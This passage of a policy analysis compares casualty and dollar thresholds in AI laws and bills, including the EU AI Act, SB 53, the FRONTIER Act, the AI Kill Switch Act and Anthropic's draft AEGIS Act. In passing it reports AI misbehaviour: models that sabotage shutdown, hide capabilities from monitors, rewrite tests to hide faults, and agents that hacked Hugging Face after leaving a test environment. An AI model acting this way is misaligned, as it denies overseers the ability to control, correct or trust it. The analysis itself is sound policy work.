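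- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the EU AI Act, one death is enough to make an incident "serious", and there is no dollar threshold. The definition covers harm that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly", a looser link than California's "materially contribute". A death could count if it happened because software wrongly put a patient at the back of a hospital's queue. It could also count as a serious incident if a recruitment system unlawfully rejected women, even if nobody was hurt and no property was damaged.

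Once the EU's high-risk rules apply to them, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, must generally report a serious incident within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and lists cyberattacks and the theft of model weights as examples. The Hugging Face hack would fit that category better than any of California's, though the category may be meant mainly for attacks on the developer.

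The EU's term for forecasting AI harm is "systemic risk", which has no casualty or dollar threshold. It covers foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. As with chemical plants, the EU describes the danger in general terms and sets a low, fairly concrete threshold for reporting. California's drafters instead put their most precise figures in the forecast, where nobody can measure the outcome.

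### Thresholds that companies set themselves

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses "severe harm", which it describes as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The lowest amounts that fit this description are 2,000 people and $200 billion, which imply a rate of $100 million per person. On those figures, the casualty threshold is about 40 times as high as SB 53's and the dollar threshold 200 times as high, although "economic damage" includes lost business and other losses that SB 53 may not count.

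xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used lower figures in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It was concerned with requests that posed a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. These are close to the figures in the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had passed two months earlier. xAI counted only deaths, however, so a gas attack that injured 500 people and killed 20 would have failed its casualty test.

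Neither company can use its own figures to narrow its duties under SB 53. If a model might help someone kill 500 people, that harm would fall below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm but be about ten times California's, so OpenAI would still have to assess the risk in the framework California requires. Companies instead use their own thresholds to help decide which capabilities need safeguards before release. OpenAI may reasonably reserve its strictest safeguards for the largest disasters, as long as it doesn't ignore smaller ones.

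xAI also turned its concern into a test that it could run. It would release a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of forbidden requests. That is a probability limit of a kind, but it limits how often a safeguard fails, not how often people die. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Working out the expected deaths would also require knowing how many people try, what they can do with the answer and how many victims each attack would claim.

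### Which designs could work for AI

Inflation indexing is the easiest to adopt, because the only data it needs is a published price index. The U.S. rules for space launch insurance, in the sections of the U.S. Code that follow *Acquiring United States Government property and services*, already use it. A launch company must insure against the largest loss that is reasonably probable, up to $500 million. If claims exceed the required insurance, the government may pay up to $1.5 billion more, and that limit has risen with inflation since January 1989 to about $4 billion. SB 53 could have included a similar clause, as SB 1047 did.

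A dollar threshold that isn't indexed to inflation stays the same until legislators change it. The U.S. Congress set the $5 million threshold for terrorism insurance in 2002, and it still applies. As introduced, the *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* would have raised it to $25 million. The version that the House debated in June 2026 raises it to $10 million for attacks from 2029 onwards. The sponsor, Mike Flood, said this would "keep this threshold in line with inflation", according to the Congressional Record. That is about right, since consumer prices rose by about 80% between 2002 and 2025 and, at 3% a year, will have doubled by 2029. The House passed the bill by 373 votes to 15, according to *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034* (Hemenway, 2026), and senators have proposed adding their version to the annual defence bill, according to the trade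 group APPA (2026).

Changing a figure by hand also risks leaving the old figure in place elsewhere. In February 2026, more than seven years after Congress raised the marine test to $2 million, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* section for joint accident investigations still gave $500,000. A collision that caused $1 million of damage would have counted as a major marine casualty under the regulation but not under the statute. The AI figures already appear in two places in California law and also in New York law.

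A lower tier for reporting would probably do the most good for the least trouble. California could keep its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion for forecasts and require a report whenever a model's listed conduct contributes to one death, several hospital stays or a few million dollars of damage. Some federal AI bills already propose lower figures for other purposes. Hospitals, insurers and victims would have most of the data on harm, but it would be harder to find out that a model was involved. Unlike the owner of a chemical plant that explodes, a developer may never learn that criminals used its model to attack a hospital. The tier would therefore need rules on keeping usage logs and on how police and victims could alert the developer.

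Seveso III's measure of person-hours would fill a gap in SB 53's dollar test, which may not count losses from interrupted services. If a model cut off electricity to 200,000 people for six hours, the disruption would come to 1.2 million person-hours, regardless of what their homes were worth. Utilities already record how many customers lose service and for how long. The directive's threshold of 1,000 person-hours would be far too low for a catastrophe, so legislators would have to choose a larger number, which would be as much a matter of judgement as the figure of 50 people.

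The launch rules in effect use an additive score, because claims for death, injury and property damage all count towards the same dollar limit. Using one in the AI laws would require more decisions, since someone would have to choose a value for each death and each grade of injury and keep those values up to date. This would make sense for a fine or an insurance requirement, where the answer has to be a sum of money and the harm has often already happened. It would be less useful for a forecast, because if a developer's estimate of deaths could easily be ten times too high or too low, adding $400 million of property damage will seldom settle whether the risk is catastrophic.

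A full probability limit is the most ambitious design, but developers do not have the data for it. The FAA's analysts can use records of past launches, engineering tests and maps of where people live. Nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted attacks with more than 50 casualties. Attackers also choose their targets and change their methods when a safeguard stops them, so even a good record from one year might be of little use for estimating the chance of an attack in the next.

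Ordinary software poses a similar problem. According to the military standard, the probability of a single software function failing is difficult to determine and cannot come from historical data, so the standard replaces probability with the software's degree of control. A program that can act on hazardous equipment without any chance for a person to intervene gets the most demanding analysis and testing, and one that only supplies information to an operator gets less. This approach would suit AI well, because a developer knows, at least for its own use of a model, which tools and accounts the model can reach and who must approve its actions. It would be less useful against misuse by strangers, where the developer can't see what the model is connected to. The standard is under review, and DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in it.

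Lawmakers could already use probability in a more modest way. SB 53 could require developers to put each catastrophic risk into a broad band, such as more or less than 1 in 1,000 a year, and to publish their reasons. The law could also set a minimum probability for "foreseeable" harm, as the FAA does for launch insurance, where it counts third-party losses with a probability of at least 1 in 10 million. The first estimates for AI would be rough, and companies would have an incentive to choose the lower band. To check the estimates, regulators would need to know how often people try to misuse each model, how often they get past its safeguards, and how much the model improves people's chances of success in controlled trials. Developers hold most of the data on misuse attempts and safeguard failures but publish little of it.

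## Should the same figures decide when a model can be stopped or a developer sued?

Two federal proposals from 2026, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, would use California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion to decide when the government can stop an AI model. California's legislators chose those figures for a disclosure law, where a mistaken estimate does less harm. The AI Kill Switch Act, which covers the power to shut models down, sets lower figures. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have used a threshold of 100 people or $1 billion to protect developers from lawsuits, so a lower threshold would have helped developers.

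| Proposal | Casualty test | Dollar test | Implied rate | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion, property only | $20 million | Secretary of Commerce, to a forecast |
| AI Kill Switch Act | At least 10 killed | At least $100 million, economic damages | $10 million | Secretary of Homeland Security, after the event |
| Draft AEGIS Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million | Federal judge, to a forecast |
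| Illinois SB 3444 | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion, rights in property | $10 million | Court hearing a lawsuit, after the event |

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same as California's. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons, and it covers help that "is not publicly available", whereas California's covers expert-level help.

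Much of the bill uses this definition as California does, to determine which risks a developer must assess and publish. Section 8 also uses it to let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover training and in-house use as well as release. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also apply to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

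The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. Except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order before the final one, so a developer could lose the use of its model for about six weeks before a judge considered the case.

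The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". People usually call a danger imminent when the harm is about to happen. Here the word describes the risk rather than the harm, and a model that could help someone make nerve gas presents a risk for as long as it is available, even if nobody is planning an attack. On that reading, "imminent" adds almost nothing to "catastrophic". A court might not accept that reading, because another part of section 8 assumes that some imminent risks leave time to warn the developer and others don't.

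If the loose reading is right, using one figure for both disclosure and suspension could lead developers to report risks less honestly. SB 53 does not penalise a company for honestly reporting a catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from their in-house use of models, normally every three months. A risk reported in that summary could then support an order to stop the model. A safety team whose estimates ran from 40 to 60 casualties would have a strong reason to report a figure below the threshold, such as 45.

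The 50-person and $1 billion figures would also be hard to change. The bill lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, partly to allow for inflation, but not these two figures.

### Ten deaths or $100 million

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) links the bill to OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The bill would require a company to keep the ability to shut down any model that cost more than $100 million in computing and brings the company at least $500 million in revenue. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to restrict the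 model or switch it off.

Under the Kill Switch Act, one kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. Both figures are a tenth of those in the first RAISE Act, so the implied rate is the same, $10 million per death. Compared with the FRONTIER Act, the dollar threshold is a tenth as high, but the minimum number of casualties is about a fifth as high (10 instead of 51), so the implied rate is about half.

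However, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) counts only deaths in its casualty test. A gas attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would pass the FRONTIER Act's casualty test but fail this one. It might still pass the dollar test, because "economic damages" normally include medical bills and lost earnings. Damages of $1 million per victim would total $51 million, which is too little, but $2 million per victim would total $102 million, which is enough. Lost business should count too, so a failure that cost an airline $120 million in ticket sales would also pass the dollar test.

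The Kill Switch Act also covers far more kinds of conduct than SB 53. The model need not help with a weapon, commit a crime or escape control. If a model's faulty calculation caused an explosion at a chemical plant and ten people died, this bill would cover it, but SB 53 would not. The bill is less clear about deliberate misuse. It requires the conduct to be "unintended by a developer or operator", but if criminals run a model to attack a hospital, they intend the attack and the developer does not.

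The figures matter less here than press summaries of the bill suggest, because three other kinds of covered incident have no figure at all:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- a model's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

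Read literally, the loss-of-control category covers a coding assistant that rewrites a test to hide a fault. But the bill requires any action to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so Homeland Security could hardly shut down a national service over one altered test. It would still have a legal basis for stepping in before anyone was hurt.

The department can issue an order only once a covered incident "has occurred". A low casualty figure makes more sense here than in a rule based on forecasts, because officials can count the deaths. The bill relies on the categories without figures to catch problems early, and the ten-death threshold lets the government act after a fatal accident that fits none of them.

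Even so, the bill may not cover the hack that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing and that covered systems are those offered to third parties. OpenAI's breach began inside a test, with a model the company had not released. The exclusion for red-teaming requires a "controlled environment", so government lawyers could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out, but the bill would still require that the company offer the model to third parties.

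### Anthropic's draft

The AEGIS Act, a draft bill that Anthropic showed congressional offices in 2026, would let the government block a model's release or use only if a risk of harm above California's figures was imminent as well as foreseeable, according to CNA, citing Politico. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend the model.

The list of dangers is shorter than California's. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. California also lists chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as murder and theft that a model commits unsupervised. According to Politico's account, a judge could not halt a model on the grounds that it was about to help someone release the chemical weapon sarin in a subway, however many people might die.

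Anthropic based the draft on its June 2026 policy framework (Anthropic, 2026), which set out a range of possible powers, some of them wider than the draft's. Under one option, an agency could act if a developer had failed to publish a required risk report, or if the independent evaluator had lacked the time or access to do the job properly. Neither condition depended on a forecast of 50 casualties. The remedies included a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation. The draft does not contradict the framework, because the company described these powers as options that lawmakers could choose from and combine, but it appears to leave out the powers whose conditions would be easiest to prove in court.

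The draft would also prohibit any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Anthropic has an interest in such a rule because the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. A high threshold for stopping a model also serves partly to protect developers from the government.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar but narrower rule. Its emergency orders would be the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A model that threatened 40 people would not present such a risk, so the rule would not stop officials from using another law against it, if one applied. If the AEGIS prohibition is as broad as Politico describes, no federal official could suspend that model on any ground. The figure of 50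 would then limit every federal power to suspend a model, including the new one.

### What a mistaken decision costs

Suspending a model can hurt people who have nothing to do with the danger. TechRepublic warns that businesses could suddenly lose a system their operations depend on, unless they have another model ready. That is a good reason to set a higher threshold for stopping a model than for writing a report about it. But a threshold based only on severity does not account for whether a suspension would do more harm than it would probably prevent.

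Suppose that suspending a model for 45 days would cost its developer and users $500 million, and that during those days the model might carry out a cyberattack that would kill 40 people and destroy $900 million of property. The Department of Transportation values each death at $14.2 million, which brings the total harm to about $1.47 billion. A suspension certain to prevent the attack would be worth its cost if the chance of the attack were above about 34%. If the attack would instead kill 5,000 people, the deaths alone would be valued at about $71 billion, and a chance of about 0.7% would be enough to justify the suspension.

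| Possible attack | Harm at $14.2 million per death | Chance at which a $500 million suspension pays for itself | Can the FRONTIER Act's power apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 deaths, $900 million of property | $1.47 billion | 34% | No, at any probability |
| 51 deaths, no property | $724 million | 69% | Yes, if the risk is "foreseeable and material" |
| 5,000 deaths, no property | $71 billion | 0.7% | Yes, if the risk is "foreseeable and material" |

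The Secretary of Commerce could not use the emergency power against the 40-death attack, even if the attack were certain to happen, and would have to look for another law or wait.

The calculation leaves out a lot. Many people would accept a cost far above $14.2 million to save a life, and a suspension may not prevent an attack if the attackers already have what they need. But a different value per death would change only the percentages, and the 40-death attack would still fall outside the power to suspend, whatever the percentage.

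As with disclosure, the exact figure matters most for attacks whose harm is naturally limited, such as one on a single hospital or a town's water supply.

### The dispute over the figures

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected to the figures in Anthropic's draft, although Encode had co-sponsored SB 53, which has the same figures. These positions are consistent, because a group can accept 50 casualties as the threshold for requiring a company to publish its plans and still think it far too high for allowing a court to intervene.

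Anthropic answered that the figures come from California law, which gives nobody the power to halt a model, and that they don't affect liability. The point about liability is stronger. In its June framework, Anthropic recommended that compliance with federal rules should not "confer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. If a model contributed to 30 deaths, the victims' families could sue, and that prospect gives a developer a reason to withdraw a dangerous model without being ordered to. But a lawsuit can't help the people who died, so liability works better for property losses than for deaths.

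Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said Anthropic had done more than other frontier laboratories. He also considered it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reported. Both have the same casualty and dollar figures, so the difference must lie elsewhere, and the most important one is probably whether a model can be suspended before a court rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can suspend a model first, and a court later reviews only whether the final order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model stays available while Commerce tries to persuade a judge.

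Under both proposals, independent evaluators who find an imminent risk must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. If a judge then took two weeks to decide, the model could remain in use for 17 days after the finding. The June framework mentioned a provisional remedy that could avoid this delay but would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period.

Requiring a judge to hear evidence first makes it harder for an official who answers to the President to suspend one company's model for political reasons while leaving a rival's equally dangerous model alone. But because a judge is already a strong safeguard against misuse, there is less need for a high casualty figure as well. Lawmakers could let a court order a suspension at ten casualties and let the Secretary act alone above 50.

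The word "imminent" could limit Anthropic's draft more than the number does. Terrorists hide their use of a model, so the government may learn of an attack only when it happens. If a judge required evidence of a particular plot, the government could rarely use its power to stop a model in time to prevent misuse by strangers, whether the threshold was 50 people or five. The power would be more useful against a model that had already escaped its developer's control, because the danger would be visible.

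### When a lower figure helps the developer

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Illinois SB 3444 in February 2026, and OpenAI supported it. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes OpenAI's support as a notable shift, since the company had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. Critics called the measure unusually permissive.

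The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) defines "critical harm" much as the first RAISE Act did. The definition covers the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages to rights in property, when a frontier model causes or materially enables it. The harm must also come about through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct that the model engages in without meaningful human intervention and that would be a crime if a person did it.

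New York's first Act used its definition to forbid the release of dangerous models. SB 3444 would instead have freed a developer from liability for critical harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a transparency report when it released the model. A developer that met the last two conditions would therefore not have been liable for critical harm it caused through carelessness. It could have skipped both documents if it reasonably foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in much the same way.

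The shield would have produced a strange result at the threshold. Suppose a developer's carelessness helped a model seriously injure 99 people, and a court awarded each of them $5 million. The developer would owe $495 million. If the same carelessness had helped the model seriously injure 100 people, the developer would owe nothing to any of them.

Lowering the threshold in SB 3444 would have made its liability shield worse for victims. If an attack seriously injured 60 people, they could have sued under the bill as written, because its threshold was 100. With California's threshold of more than 50, the shield would have covered the attack and they could not have sued. But in a disclosure law, a lower threshold adds to the developer's duties, because the developer must plan for attacks on 60 people as well as those on 100.

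The two sides would also change places in arguments about what the words mean:

| Disputed point | What a developer wants in a duty or a stopping power | What a developer wants in a liability shield |
|---|---|---|
| Casualty and dollar figures | High | Low |
| "Serious injury" | Only grave injuries | Broken bones and short hospital stays too |
| Lost income | Left out | Included |
| A series of linked attacks | Counted one by one | Added together |
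| The model's part in the harm | Minor | Large enough to have "materially enabled" it |

To use the shield in the last row, a developer would have to show that its model had at least materially enabled the harm, although companies normally deny that their products caused a disaster. Its lawyers could argue both positions in the alternative, but a jury might find the combination hard to believe. SB 3444 also omits the words "single incident", so a developer might have tried to reach 100 by adding together the victims of several attacks.

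Supporters of a liability limit can argue that one disaster could bankrupt a developer, and that the limit gives companies a reason to publish their safety plans. The risk of bankruptcy does not justify a limit that starts at 100 victims, because 100 claims of $10 million each total $1 billion, which a company with several billion dollars in yearly revenue could pay. Unlike the federal rules for space launches, SB 3444 required no insurance and named nobody else to pay the victims.

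The FRONTIER Act uses the figures in its definition of catastrophic risk both to support emergency orders and to set the scope of an immunity for the independent evaluators that the largest developers must hire. Nobody could sue a licensed evaluator over losses that resulted when a catastrophic risk materialised in a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the evaluator caused through wilful misconduct, which the claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a wilfully dishonest evaluation led to $2 billion of property damage and no injuries, the owners could not sue the evaluator.

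If Congress lowered the FRONTIER Act's casualty figure from 50 to 10, the Secretary of Commerce could stop more models, but evaluators would also be immune for more disasters. To expand only the Secretary's power, Congress would have to set a separate threshold for the immunity.

The Illinois Senate extended the committee deadline for SB 3444 three times and then, on 22 May, sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). No further action had followed by mid-June.

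In July Governor J.B. Pritzker instead signed SB 315, a disclosure law that McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes as closely aligned with those of California and New York. It adds yearly outside audits. SB 315 contains no private right of action, so victims cannot sue a developer for breaking it. That alone does not take away an ordinary negligence claim, though the title of Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* suggests otherwise. SB 3444 would have removed negligence claims for the largest disasters.

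### What industry objects to

The trade groups object mainly to having many different state laws, not to the figures of 50 people or $1 billion. Matt Schruers, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wants a single national standard. He warned in March 2026 that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA also asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, arguing that it could fragment regulation, but the governor signed it.

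CCIA's economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, by CCIA's count, and very few can have dealt with catastrophic harm. Because the estimate covers state AI laws in general, it doesn't indicate what a threshold of 50 casualties costs a developer.

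California and New York use the same harm figures, and the FRONTIER Act copies them, so the figures vary less than most other parts of these laws. Developers have more reason to complain about different reporting deadlines. CSIS describes the casualty and economic thresholds in US bills as high, which also makes it hard to argue that the figures are a heavy burden.

The objection that the laws are too vague is stronger when the government can stop a model. "Foreseeable", "material" and "imminent" have no numbers attached. Under a disclosure law, a company that is unsure whether a risk qualifies can describe it anyway with little downside. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could shut down a product for 45 days based on their reading of the same words. The bill reduces this problem a little by requiring a final order to include an assessment that applies any methods the Secretary has published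 for judging such risks, but nothing in section 8 requires the Secretary to publish any.

Lowering the figure would not make these words clearer. Lawmakers who want more certainty could add conditions that an outsider can check, such as a model repeatedly getting past its developer's access controls. The Kill Switch Act moves in this direction, although its phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" is at least as open to argument as "imminent".

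### The bills in December 2026

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by 1 December 2026. The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, elected House Democratic caucus chair on 18 November, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January lapses and must be reintroduced.

In November, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump's administration has rejected calls for more oversight of AI, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting, or 290 votes in a full House. A bill creating a power to stop models would probably need Republican support or the President's signature.

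Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, its Republican co-author, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

The rewrite would also change how the bill treats state law. The July text would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations on developers for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this ban. Under an outline that Trahan released on 19 November, the bill would instead override only state laws that protect people less than the federal one, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu has also said he would reject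 a bill that stops states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. The full text of the new version had not appeared by the end of November, so its casualty and dollar figures could still change.

If Congress adopts that rule, a state could keep or pass a disclosure law with a threshold of 20 people, because the state law would make developers plan for more kinds of disaster than the federal law does. But a lower threshold would not always count as more protective. If a state lowered the threshold for evaluators' immunity to 20 people, more victims would lose the right to sue.
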